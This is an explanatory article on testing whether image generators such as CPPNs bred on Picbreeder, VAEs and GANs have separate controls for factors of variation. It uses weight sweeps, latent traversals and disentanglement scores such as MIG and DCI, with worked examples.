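# Testing whether generative networks learn separate, meaningful factors

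## Generators, factors of variation and what separate control means

A generator is a neural network that produces an output, such as an image, from its inputs and its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on the next. People usually judge a generator by its pictures. A separate question is whether each property that a person might want to change in a picture, such as how far a mouth is open, has its own control somewhere in the network.

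A generator that draws a face may have one weight that opens and closes the mouth without changing anything else. Or every weight that moves the mouth may also shift the eyes and bend the jaw. A single picture, however good, can't show which is the case, because it shows the output at only one setting of the weights. Separate control depends on how the output changes at nearby settings.

Seeing many faces from the same generator does not settle it either. Suppose faces differ only in mouth opening, *m*, and head width, *w*, and that a generator has two controls, *a* and *b*. In a direct generator, *m* = *a* and *w* = *b*. In a mixed generator, *m* = *a* + *b* and *w* = *a* − *b*. The mixed generator can draw every face that the direct one can, with *a* = (*m* + *w*)/2 and *b* = (*m* − *w*)/2, so their collections of possible faces are identical. However, raising *a* alone opens the mouth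 in the direct generator, while in the mixed generator it opens the mouth and widens the head. (Raising *a* and *b* together by the same amount does move the mouth alone in the mixed generator, which is why a careful test has to try combinations of controls as well as single ones.)

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, compare an image whose parts cannot be controlled separately to a face seen in clouds. An observer can pick out eyes, a nose and a mouth, but when the wind moves the cloud, the face dissolves. Nobody expects its eyes to close or its expression to change. A face drawn by a generator might also have parts that exist only for the viewer.

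### Two kinds of generator

Most image generators turn a list of numbers into an image. The list is the latent vector, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *zₙ*), and each number in it is a latent dimension. The generator is a function *x* = *g*(*z*), where *x* is the whole image. An experimenter can test the generator with a latent traversal, which means changing one latent dimension in steps, keeping the others and all the weights fixed, and looking at the resulting row of images.

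A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, works differently. Its inputs describe one pixel, and its output is the colour of that pixel:

(*h*, *s*, *v*) = *f*(*x*, *y*, *d*), with *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²).

Here *x* and *y* are the pixel's coordinates, each running from −1 to 1, and *d* is its distance from the centre of the picture. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the picture, at any resolution. A CPPN has no latent vector, so each network draws only one picture, and getting a different one requires changing the network. The natural test is a weight sweep, in which the experimenter moves one connection weight through a range of values, leaves the rest fixed, and redraws the picture at each step.

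The weights of a latent-vector generator can also be swept, but this alters *g* itself, and potentially every image it can produce, whereas a traversal only moves among the images that *g* already offers. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) draw attention to this difference in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, since most published work on interpretable image generators varies inputs or activations, while their experiments vary weights. A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other. It seems quite possible for a generator's latent dimensions to control separate factors while its weights do not.

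### Factored and entangled, unified and fractured

A factor of variation is a property of the output that can change while the others stay fixed. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, give the example of a photographed scene, which depends on the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces. Moving a lamp changes the lighting but not the shape of a vase. These factors are so thoroughly mixed in the pixels that one object's shadow can look like another's edge.

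Which properties count as factors is partly a matter of judgement. The length of a person's left leg can be measured, but Huizinga and colleagues point out that one human leg rarely becomes much longer or shorter than the other, while leg length differs considerably between people. The sensible factor for ordinary human bodies is therefore the length of both legs together.

A network is factored with respect to a set of factors if independent factors have separate controls. It is entangled if one control changes several factors that ought to vary independently. A shower with separate hot and cold taps is entangled, because turning either tap changes both the temperature and the flow. A shower with one handle for temperature and another for flow is factored. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which one set of neurons changes both a person's hair colour and the foliage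 in the background.

The other two terms, unified and fractured, describe how a network represents a regularity, such as left-right symmetry, rather than a set of independent factors. A network is unified if it represents the regularity once and reuses it. It is fractured if several disconnected pieces each represent part of the regularity and must agree for the output to look right. For example, a body plan is unified if one setting controls the length of both legs. It is fractured if each leg has its own setting, and the person can then walk comfortably only as long as the two settings match. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* gives the example of a system that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with an unrelated one.

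A small CPPN shows how the difference arises. Its neurons can apply functions such as the Gaussian *G*(*u*) = 2*e*^(−*u*²) − 1, which has the same value at *u* and −*u*. A neuron that applies *G* to the horizontal coordinate *x* outputs about 0.70 at both *x* = 0.4 and *x* = −0.4. Any later neuron that receives only this value and the height *y* must produce the same pattern on the left and right. The same set of weights then draws both eyes of a face, so changing one of these weights alters both eyes.

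Another CPPN can draw an identical face with no such neuron. One group of neurons draws the eye around *x* = −0.4, and a different group, with its own weights, draws the matching eye around *x* = 0.4, so changing a weight in one group enlarges only one eye.

Kumar and colleagues join the two pairs into single names, "fractured entangled representation" for the bad case and "unified factored representation" for the ideal. The faults may well tend to occur together, but they are separate faults, and a network can have one without the other:

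- *Unified but entangled.* A single weight sets the size of both eyes, and the same weight also sets the width of the head. Sweeping it always leaves a symmetric face. Nobody can use it to put large eyes on a narrow head.
- *Factored but fractured.* Each eye has its own weights, and these touch neither the mouth nor the head. Every sweep is clean and local. To enlarge the eyes of a normal face, however, someone has to make two changes of exactly the same size.

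A short representation can be unified but still entangled, so the common view that a good representation is simply a short one leaves out the requirement that it be factored. Storing a regularity once saves space, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the most compressed network for drawing a given face need not have any control for winking or widening the jaw, because a single still picture contains no winks.

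A network needs a control for one eye to produce a wink, so one-sided controls are not a defect in themselves. In the factored but fractured case, they are a problem when the network has no single control that moves both eyes together.

### Where the idea of disentangling came from

Disentangling factors of variation became a stated goal of machine learning in the early 2010s, and "disentangled" is now the usual term for "factored". Much work on recognition then aimed at invariance, meaning features that stay the same when something irrelevant changes. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) describes the problem with faces. A system that recognises expressions doesn't need the person's identity, even though identity may account for most of the pixel differences between two photographs. Invariant features therefore discard identity, which makes them unsuitable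 for a system that has to recognise the person.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that, because it is often hard to know in advance which factors will matter, the most robust approach is to separate as many factors as possible while losing as little information as is practical. For a video of people, this would mean keeping identity, action and pose relative to the camera, and representing each separately. They also suggested that the data might help, because different factors tend to change independently of each other and only a few change at a time from one moment to the next.

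Bengio and colleagues mainly proposed reading factors out of an image, whereas sweeps test whether a generator can set them. They briefly discussed generation, noting that most models of the time built an image by adding features together. Addition is too weak for this, because adding a "shift" feature to a picture of a cup does not yield a shifted cup. They left open what training objective would produce disentangled representations, and whether any special objective was needed. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) described disentangling as almost like solving in advance any task relevant to the data. Later work complicated this view considerably, in part by proving that data alone do not determine the factors.

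### Looking inside a CPPN

Researchers use CPPNs because they are unusually easy to inspect, although they are tiny next to modern image generators and nobody uses them to make realistic pictures. Each neuron multiplies its incoming values by the connection weights, adds the results and applies its function to the sum, which gives one number per pixel. Recording that number at every pixel gives an image of the neuron's output, just as recording the final output gives the image of the whole network.

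Huizinga and colleagues colour these images red for −1, black for 0 and white for 1. The image for the neuron that applies *G* to *x* has a white vertical band down the middle, which fades to black at about *x* = ±0.83 and to dark red at the sides. A neuron that applies a sine function to a large multiple of *x* produces a row of stripes. Later neurons combine such patterns, and a reader can follow the images to see where in the network a symmetric pattern, or an eye, first appears. If the early images are already symmetric and the later ones stay symmetric, this is evidence that the network represents the symmetry once. If the hidden images are lopsided and only the final picture is symmetric, the network has probably assembled the two halves separately. These images describe the network only at its current weights, so they suggest what a sweep would do, but the sweep is still necessary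 to check.

A second advantage is that a CPPN's picture is a complete record of what the network does, since it covers every pixel in the frame. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, contrast this with large language models, which have too many possible inputs for anyone to display all their responses. So when two CPPNs produce the same picture, an outside observer can't tell them apart at that resolution. Kumar and colleagues used this property by training networks to copy pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, then comparing the insides of these networks with those of the networks that produced the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) studies the same setting because a close match to the target image didn't show whether the network reused the regularities in it.

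### How Picbreeder bred its networks

The originals in that comparison came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own CPPN, and selected between one and 14 of them as parents. The site then produced 15 offspring, and the visitor chose again. Visitors could publish results they liked, and anyone else could "branch" a published image, meaning continue breeding from it.

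Branching let Picbreeder users continue from images that others had evolved. This mattered because people get tired, and users of earlier single-person systems typically stopped after 10 to 20 generations, often before anything interesting had appeared. Secretan and colleagues give an example in which a user needed 40 generations to reach a landscape from scratch, and a branch from it reached a new landscape in only 14 more. The skull took 74 generations and the butterfly took 90, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). By 2011 users had published over 7,000 images. The site had no target image, although users sometimes had one in mind.

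The algorithm that produced the offspring was a version of NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies. NEAT evolves the wiring of a network along with its weights. It starts with very small networks and changes them by mutation:

- Each weight has some chance of changing. The new value is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the old value, with a variance of 1.
- Occasionally, NEAT adds a connection between two neurons that had none.
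- Occasionally, it inserts a new neuron into an existing connection, with a function from a fixed set that includes sine, cosine, Gaussian and sigmoid (an S-shaped curve).

When a user picked several parents, the algorithm could also cross them. NEAT gives every neuron and connection an identifying number when it first appears, and uses these numbers to line up matching parts of two networks. The offspring inherits each shared part from one parent at random, along with every part that only one parent has. Picbreeder had no mutation that deleted anything, so networks grew over the generations. A symmetric pattern that appeared early could remain as later neurons built on it.

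A user looking at the 15 offspring of a single parent saw how random changes to that network affected its picture. This resembles a weight sweep, although a mutation may alter many weights at once. Picbreeder later added an "Image DNA viewer", which showed the pattern at each neuron and let users adjust individual weights.

Some of the order in these networks comes from the design. Gaussian neurons make symmetry easy to produce, and sine neurons do the same for repetition. Secretan and colleagues also built in a factored control by choosing hue, saturation and brightness as outputs, so that users could evolve the greyscale outline of a picture separately from its colour. The design does not account for everything, though. When Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs with random selection instead of human choices, the pictures had visible structure but resembled nothing familiar. More recently,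 *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilt the system with vision-language models, which process both images and text, in place of the human users, to study which conditions made the original so productive.

The best-documented example of separate control in a Picbreeder network is a picture that its maker titled "Spotlight Casting Shadow". Huizinga and colleagues found connections that change only the size of the object, others that change only its shadow, and others that change only the spotlight. They also found connections that make the object and shadow grow or shrink together, as they would if the object were really casting the shadow. The network's layout matches these findings, with a group of connections that affects both object and shadow feeding two further groups, one for each. A person can therefore edit the object and shadow together at one level of the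 network or separately at another.

Not every Picbreeder network controls the parts of its image separately. In an image titled "Dolphin", the eye, snout, head and the water behind are easy to tell apart, but most of the network's connections change all of them at once.

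## How to sweep one weight or latent dimension and read the result

A sweep is simple to run, but it is harder to choose the starting point and range and to decide what counts as a change.

### The procedure

The same steps work for a weight and for a latent dimension:

1. Choose a starting point. For a CPPN, this is normally the network with its own weights. For a generator that takes a latent vector, it is one particular vector.
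2. Choose one control and note its current value.
3. Choose a range of values and a step size.
4. Set the control to each value in turn, keep all the others at their starting values, and draw the picture each time.
5. Compare these pictures with the one at the starting point, and record which factors of variation moved.
6. Put the control back and repeat with the next one.

For latent dimension *i*, the pictures in step 4 are

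*x*(*t*) = *g*(*z*₁, …, *zᵢ*₋₁, *t*, *zᵢ*₊₁, …, *zₙ*),

where *t* runs through the chosen range.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe a standard sweep for variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image into a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image and so acts as the generator. Burgess and colleagues encode a real image, then vary one dimension of its latent vector from −3 to 3. They use this range because training pushes each latent dimension towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and about 99.7% of such a distribution lies between −3 and 3.

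*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) gives the usual rule for step 5. The result is good if the dimension affects only one meaningful factor, and the factors are still entangled if it affects more than one. The rule doesn't cover a control that changes nothing. A control that changes only part of a factor, such as one half of a mouth, would also wrongly count as a good result.

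### Weights, latent dimensions and activations

A latent traversal is the natural test of whether a person could steer the finished generator. A weight sweep shows which kinds of change training and mutation can easily make, since both work by altering weights. Kumar and colleagues argue that learning is easier if networks with nearby weights still preserve the basic regularities of the picture.

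There is a third option, which is to change a neuron's activation, meaning its output, while leaving all the weights as they are. The difference from a weight sweep is easiest to see in a CPPN, where each neuron produces one value per pixel. A later neuron receives the sum

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*h*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*x*, *y*) + …,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the images of the earlier neurons and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are connection weights. Raising *w*₁ by an amount δ adds δ*h*₁(*x*, *y*) to the sum. In other words, the sweep mixes in more of the first neuron's image, along one connection only. Adding a constant *c* to the first neuron's output instead adds *c* × *w*₁ at every pixel, and it also affects every other neuron that receives this output. An activation change therefore tests all of a neuron's outgoing connections at once.

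The sum also explains why symmetric hidden images tend to go with symmetric sweeps. Adding more of a symmetric *h*₁ to other symmetric patterns keeps the picture symmetric. A lopsided *h*₁ can contribute to a symmetric picture only if other patterns cancel its lopsidedness, and changing *w*₁ alone disrupts that cancellation.

Sheppard and colleagues scale the colours of each neuron's hidden image to that neuron's own lowest and highest values, so a faint pattern looks as vivid as a strong one. The hidden images therefore don't show how much each neuron matters, but a sweep shows how much of the pattern reaches the final picture.

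### A worked example with three generators

Suppose that faces differ in mouth opening, *m*, and head width, *w*, both measured as departures from an average face. A negative *m* is then a mouth more closed than average. Three generators draw such faces:

- Generator A has *m* = *a* and *w* = *b*.
- Generator B has *m* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *w* = (*b* − *a*)/√2.
- Generator C sets the opening of the left half of the mouth with *a*, the opening of the right half with *b*, and head width with a third control, *c*.

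The experimenter starts each generator with every control at 0 and sweeps *a* from −1 to 1.

| Generator | *a* = −1 | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mouth −1, head 0 | mouth 0, head 0 | mouth 1, head 0 |
| B | mouth −0.71, head 0.71 | mouth 0, head 0 | mouth 0.71, head −0.71 |
| C | left half −1, right half 0, head 0 | all 0 | left half 1, right half 0, head 0 |

In A, only the mouth moves. In B, the head narrows as the mouth opens. In C, the left half of the mouth opens while the right half stays still.

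B is easy to repair, although it may look as faulty as C. We can define two new controls, *p* and *q*, by setting *a* = (*p* − *q*)/√2 and *b* = (*p* + *q*)/√2. Then *a* + *b* = √2*p* and *b* − *a* = √2*q*, so *m* = *p* and *w* = *q*. The new controls are the old axes turned by 45°, and with them B behaves exactly like A, without any change inside the generator. The entanglement came from the basis, which is the set of directions the experimenter chose for describing the controls.

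Something close to B turned up in Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. They gave people sliders for the latent dimensions of several generators. One participant, working with a VAE that drew small white shapes, found a slider for size and two sliders that each moved the shape diagonally. The VAE had separated position from size but had put position on slanted axes. (The slanted movement was also nonlinear, so a plain rotation would not have repaired it completely.)

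Looking at one coordinate at a time can also hide clear structure in data. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) plots two factors whose joint distribution has a sharp edge parallel to one axis. The edge is easy to see in the distribution of one factor alone, but after a 45° rotation it is not visible in the distribution of either coordinate. The paper's training method is designed to find such edges and realign them with the axes.

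A rotation helps less with C. The combination (*a* + *b*)/√2 moves both halves of the mouth together, which is the control a person would want, but the other combination, (*a* − *b*)/√2, only makes the mouth lopsided. Every setting of B gives a normal face, but C gives a symmetric face only when *a* = *b*, whichever axes are used. Forcing *a* and *b* to be equal fixes this by removing one control.

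Changing B's two controls in any random direction produces another normal face. In C, only about 6% of the directions in *a* and *b* do, even if we allow the difference between the two halves to be up to a tenth of their sum. If the mouth had ten independently controlled pieces, and the mismatched part of a change could again be at most a tenth of the shared part, fewer than one direction in a billion would produce a normal face.

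Kumar and colleagues swept weights along random directions to answer the objection that they had looked at their networks in the wrong basis. They picked a random column of weights from a random layer and moved the whole column along a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The Picbreeder skull stayed symmetric under these sweeps, but a gradient-trained copy did not.

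### Sweeps of 13 Picbreeder networks

Huizinga and colleagues ran the first weight sweeps of Picbreeder networks. They built CPPN-X, a program that lets a user change any connection's weight, watch the picture change in real time, and label the connection. They modelled it closely on the Picbreeder website's code so that their results would apply to the pictures people had bred there.

They swept the weight of each connection in turn from −3 to 3, the lowest and highest values it could have. They usually used steps of 0.1, which gives 61 pictures per sweep, and rarely 0.01. They then described in words how the picture changed. Once every connection had a label, they merged similar labels. For example, "Move Spotlight Left-Right" and "Move Spotlight Up-Down" both became "Spotlight Only".

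They also ignored changes to the background that appeared only when the weight was about 1 unit or more from its original value. A rule like this is reasonable, because nearly any weight will disturb the whole picture if it moves far enough. But this one is fairly generous. Picbreeder's mutations had a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of mutations to a given weight would move it that far.

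Huizinga and colleagues labelled 13 networks in this way. They chose one, "Spotlight Casting Shadow", because it seemed to contain a distinct object, a shadow that should depend on the object, and a spotlight that should not. The other 12 were the networks that users had branched most often. All 13, even those whose pictures looked like arbitrary patterns, had at least some connections that changed a single sensible aspect of the picture, although the number and quality of these connections varied.

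The sample favors heavily branched networks, which are probably among the easiest to vary, because users branch from a picture when they like it and can get interesting variations from it. The heavily entangled "Dolphin" had too few branches to be among the top 12. The 13 networks show that separate control exists on Picbreeder, but CPPNs do not have it automatically, as "Dolphin" shows. These data can't show how common separate control is among the thousands of other published pictures.

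Huizinga and colleagues used these sweeps to find the separate and joint controls in "Spotlight Casting Shadow". They then coloured the network diagram by label to see where each control sat. The diagram has an early group for the spotlight, in addition to the object-and-shadow group and the two groups it feeds. Everything then passes through a last group that changes the brightness of the whole picture without altering shapes.

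In the diagram, connections run from the object-only group into the shadow-only group, so we might expect changes to the object to disturb the shadow. The researchers replaced these connections with connections from a constant input and still got a faithful copy of the picture, which showed that the original connections had been supplying only a constant. This extra test was useful because it explained a result that the sweeps alone had left unclear.

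The layout also explains why no connection changes the object and the spotlight but not the shadow. No part of the network processes only the object and the spotlight together.

The researchers acknowledged that all these labels depend on human judgement. They published videos of sweeps and diagrams of all 13 labelled networks so that readers could disagree. They also had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, check the labels, but for only one of the networks.

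### Canalization

Huizinga and colleagues took a biological perspective and were mainly interested in canalization, in which some ways of varying become resistant to genetic change, so that evolution is more likely to proceed through others, which may be more useful. In human legs, the ability to change one leg alone has shrunk, and an ability to change both together has appeared. Generator C would become canalized in this sense if a single control replaced its two mouth controls.

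Canalization overlaps with the distinction between unified and factored representation, but it also concerns the network's history. Whether a network is factored or entangled depends on what its controls do now, while canalization is about how the available variations arose and which of them mutation is likely to produce. A sweep of a finished network can show only the outcome, so the researchers also looked at its ancestors.

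NEAT gives each connection an identifying number that passes from parent to offspring, so the researchers could follow single connections through all the ancestors of a picture called "Man Standing Silhouette". In an early ancestor, "Doorknob", one connection changes only the size and shape of the keyhole. After 61 generations, the same connection changes only the size of the object in "Spotlight Casting Shadow". Another 35 generations later, it changes only the size and shape of the man. The connection resizes the central shape in all three pictures, even though they look very different.

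Larger structures could persist too. A network called "Ghost Face Spooky" contains a neuron whose image is a crude face, and many later faces descend from it. This inner face changed dramatically in some lines of descent but stayed almost the same in others, where the variety came from elsewhere in the network. The researchers suggest that separate controls may rarely arise but become common as descendants keep and accumulate them. That seems plausible, although these are selected examples and not a count of how often controls survive.

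### Wiring and the number of descendants

The wiring of "Spotlight Casting Shadow" matches its controls, so Huizinga and colleagues asked whether such wiring is typical. They had no general way to measure canalization, so they instead measured the wiring of all 9,585 networks in their copy of the Picbreeder database.

The researchers measured each network's modularity and hierarchy. Modularity is high if the neurons fall into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. For a given division into groups, it is the share of connections that lie within a group, minus the share expected if the connections were random. The network's score is the highest value over all divisions, which the researchers approximated. Hierarchy is high if a few neurons can influence many others while most can influence only a few. The researchers counted how many neurons each neuron can reach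 through the connections, then averaged the gaps between these counts and the largest one. They subtracted from each score the average for ten random networks with the same numbers of neurons and connections.

They then compared the scores with each picture's "fitness", which they defined as the number of published pictures that a single user had bred directly from it. The correlation was 0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy. Squared, these correlations mean that modularity accounts for about 0.07% of the variation in fitness and hierarchy for about 0.14%. With more than 9,000 networks, correlations this small can still be statistically significant. The researchers pointed out that fitness is also a noisy measure, since a picture on the website's front page could collect many more descendants than an equally good one elsewhere. Such noise would tend to weaken a real correlation, but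 it is not evidence that a strong one exists.

The figures also depended on the choice of random networks. An earlier draft of the paper gave correlations of 0.034 and 0.080, and reported that the median Picbreeder network exceeded its random counterparts in hierarchy by 0.334. In the revised analysis, which accounted for Picbreeder networks being related to one another, this median excess fell to 0.00018. Picbreeder networks may still be slightly more hierarchical than chance, but the difference is far too small to explain much.

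A network's wiring is also only loosely related to whether it has separate controls. In "Spotlight Casting Shadow", the automatic method found only two groups, roughly one for the object and one for the spotlight and shadow, while the hand labels divided the network more finely. In other pictures the match was less clear, especially where objects overlapped. The researchers also saw networks that had separate controls despite low scores on both measures. The sweeps are therefore still needed to judge a network, even when its wiring diagram is available.

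### How to misread a sweep

**The range is too wide.** The range from −3 to 3 suits a latent dimension only if its values spread that far. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) describes VAEs in which some dimensions had a standard deviation much smaller than 1. If the standard deviation were 0.3, a value of 3 would lie ten standard deviations from the centre. The decoder would not have been trained on such values, so a distorted picture there would be poor evidence of entanglement. The study instead set each dimension's range by multiplying its lowest and highest values over 128 images by 1.5. Ross and colleagues used the observed lowest and highest values without a margin.

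A safe range for one control can also be too wide for two at once. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) tested generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which are another common kind of image generator. It moved along two directions together to make a grid of pictures. For an existing method called GANSpace, the pictures along each single direction were fairly stable, but those in the corners of the grid deteriorated. (A corner of a square grid is about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the middle of an edge, which may be part of the reason.)

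**The step is too coarse.** Burgess and colleagues trained a standard VAE on pictures of a single blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions. Across much of the range, a small step moved the blob slightly, but at some points an equally small step made it jump. Pictures near these points sometimes contained two blobs. A sweep with large steps could skip over such a point, and the jump would look like ordinary movement.

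Cyclic factors such as rotation cause a related problem. In the study by Ross and colleagues, a barely rotated shape looked nearly identical to one rotated almost a full turn, which made some questions very hard for participants. Someone who compared only the two ends of that sweep would conclude that the control did nothing.

**A single sweep has only one starting point.** Suppose that mouth opening is *m* = *a* × *b*. If *b* is 0, sweeping *a* has no effect. If *b* is 1, raising *a* opens the mouth, and if *b* is −1, raising *a* closes it. A sweep from any one of these starting points is therefore misleading about what *a* does in general. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* found that the directions that most change a large GAN's pictures shift severely from one starting vector to another. With a latent-vector generator, the remedy is to repeat the sweep from many vectors. A CPPN draws only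 one picture, so the closest equivalent is to sweep the same connection in related networks, as Huizinga and colleagues did with the descendants of "Doorknob".

A network with hundreds of weights may well have a few that give attractive sweeps by luck. Kumar and colleagues say they selected the sweeps in their paper, aiming to show each kind of network at its best while staying broadly representative. They also released every sweep for the skull, the butterfly and the apple. One of the apple's weights swings the stem around the top of the fruit and changes nothing else. This striking result shows only that such a control exists, and a claim about the whole network needs the complete set of sweeps.

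**Some controls do nothing.** *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* set aside a category of latent dimensions with no noticeable effect, and Huizinga and colleagues left connections with little or no effect out of their main diagram. Leaving these out makes a diagram easier to read, but it changes the share of controls that count as clean. Suppose that 60 of a network's 100 weights do nothing, 20 change one factor and 20 change several. Clean controls are then 20% of all the weights, but 50% of those that have any effect. An author should state which figure is meant, and the same applies to numerical scores calculated from sweeps. An inactive weight may also be inactive only at the starting point, like *a* in the example above when *b* is 0.

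**The viewer supplies the labels.** A person who expects to see a face will describe changes in terms of eyes and mouths. The viewer also decides which labels to merge, which can change the result. A connection that moves the spotlight diagonally counts as entangled if left-right and up-down movement are separate factors, but as clean if both belong to "Spotlight Only".

Some evidence also suggests that people learn little from rows of still pictures. Ross and colleagues compared generators that had one control per true factor with autoencoders that mixed the factors heavily. Autoencoders are like VAEs but without the pressure towards a normal distribution. In one task, participants saw pictures of one dimension at different values, then judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. Participants' results did not clearly differ between the two kinds of generator. Those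 who thought aloud said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension did.

In another task, participants moved sliders to reproduce a target picture. With the white shapes, they succeeded on 75% of the questions when each slider controlled one true factor, but only 15% with the autoencoder. With a second dataset, of wavy lines, the figures were 83% and 34%. Each task had only 15 participants per dataset, and sliders were not the only difference between the two tasks, since one was a multiple-choice quiz and the other gave constant feedback. Even so, the gap is large enough that anyone labelling sweeps would do well to move the controls by hand, several at a time, before naming what each one does.

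## Turning a sweep into a score

A person who watches a sweep and writes "mouth only" has judged that the mouth changed and that nothing else did. To replace that label with a number, an experimenter needs a list of factors, a way to measure each one, and a rule for combining the measurements. Most published scores use factors from synthetic datasets, in which a program generated every picture from known settings such as an object's size and position.

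Most of these scores also work in the opposite direction from a sweep. The experimenter starts with pictures whose factors are known, runs them through an encoder, and looks at how the latent dimensions vary.

### Scores that need labelled factors

One early score came with the β-VAE, a VAE trained with a stronger version of the usual penalty on its latent vectors. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, describe the procedure:

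1. Choose one factor, such as head width, and fix its value.
2. Draw pairs of pictures that share this value and otherwise vary at random. Encode both pictures and take the absolute difference in each latent dimension.
3. Average the differences over many pairs, which gives one number per dimension.
4. Repeat for every factor, and train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from these averages. The score is its accuracy.

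If one dimension represents head width, it should barely vary while head width stays the same. The FactorVAE score uses this more directly, by finding the dimension that varies least and then picking the factor that most often goes with it.

Suppose that in generators A and B from the worked example, mouth opening and head width are independent and normally distributed, and an encoder recovers the controls *a* and *b* exactly. Generator A has one control per factor, so both methods score 100%. In generator B, whose axes are turned by 45°, *a* and *b* vary equally whichever factor stays fixed, so both methods score 50%, which is chance.

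If we turn the axes by 30° instead, *m* = 0.87*a* + 0.5*b* and *w* = 0.87*b* − 0.5*a*. Sweeping *a* opens the mouth and also narrows the head, by more than half as much. But *a* still varies less than *b* when the mouth is fixed, and more than *b* when the head is fixed, so both scores return to 100%. Chen and colleagues criticised the β-VAE score for not checking whether factors line up with single dimensions, and listed the FactorVAE score as one that does, but in this example neither score detects the misalignment.

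**The mutual information gap.** Chen and colleagues proposed a score based on mutual information, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about one quantity that disappear when another becomes known. For each factor *vₖ*, they find the two latent dimensions with the most information about it, *I*ₖ⁽¹⁾ and *I*ₖ⁽²⁾. The mutual information gap, or MIG, is

MIG = (1/*K*) Σₖ (*I*ₖ⁽¹⁾ − *I*ₖ⁽²⁾) / *H*(*vₖ*),

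where *K* is the number of factors and *H*(*vₖ*) is the entropy of the factor, meaning the total uncertainty about it. The score runs from 0 to 1.

If four faces are equally common, with *m* and *w* each either −1 or 1, each factor has an entropy of 1 bit. In A, *a* gives 1 bit about the mouth and *b* gives none, and the reverse holds for the head, so MIG is 1. In B, *a* = (*m* − *w*)/√2. Half the time *a* is 0, which gives no information about the mouth, and half the time it is ±1.41, which determines the mouth. So *a* gives 0.5 bits about the mouth on average. By symmetry, *b* also gives 0.5 bits about the mouth, and each gives 0.5 bits about the head, so MIG is 0.

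Continuous dimensions need an approximation, so *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) encodes 10,000 pictures and sorts each dimension's values into 20 bins.

**Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.** Eastwood and Williams proposed these three scores, together known as DCI, in 2018. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate and extend them. The experimenter trains a probe, which is a simple model that predicts each factor from the latent vector, and reads off how much the probe relies on each dimension. Let *Rᵢₖ* be the importance of dimension *i* for factor *k*, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Let *Pᵢₖ* be the same numbers rescaled so that they add up to 1 for each dimension. With *L* dimensions and *K* factors,

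*Dᵢ* = 1 + Σₖ *Pᵢₖ* log_*K* *Pᵢₖ*,

Completenessₖ = 1 + Σᵢ *Rᵢₖ* log_*L* *Rᵢₖ*.

*Dᵢ* is 1 if dimension *i* matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all factors. The overall disentanglement score, *D*, is the average of the *Dᵢ*, weighted by each dimension's importance. A factor's completeness is 1 if it depends on only one dimension, and overall completeness is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

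For A, a linear probe gives *m* = *a* and *w* = *b*. The importances are 1 and 0, so *D* = 1. For B, it gives *m* = 0.71*a* + 0.71*b* and *w* = 0.71*b* − 0.71*a*. Each dimension's importance is split equally between the two factors, so each *Dᵢ* = 1 + 2 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0, and *D* = 0.

Informativeness is 1 for both generators because the probe predicts perfectly. Eastwood and colleagues added an explicitness score, which is high when even a very simple probe predicts well. B also gets the maximum explicitness score, since a linear probe is enough. High informativeness and explicitness with low *D* therefore suggest a generator like B, which a change of axes would fix.

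The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is also worth including. It pairs each factor with a different latent dimension to make the correlations as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) lists it among the three most common scores in research on recovering true factors.

The table below also includes generator C, which controls the two halves of the mouth separately. We assume that all the faces in the dataset are symmetric, so C's two mouth controls always have equal values for these faces. We also assume that the probe relies on the two controls equally.

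| Score | A | 30° turn | B (45° turn) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| MIG | 1 | about 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *D* | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.68 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1 |

The numbers mean little on their own, because one fairly mild fault in the 30° generator gives anything from 0.05 to 100%, depending on the score.

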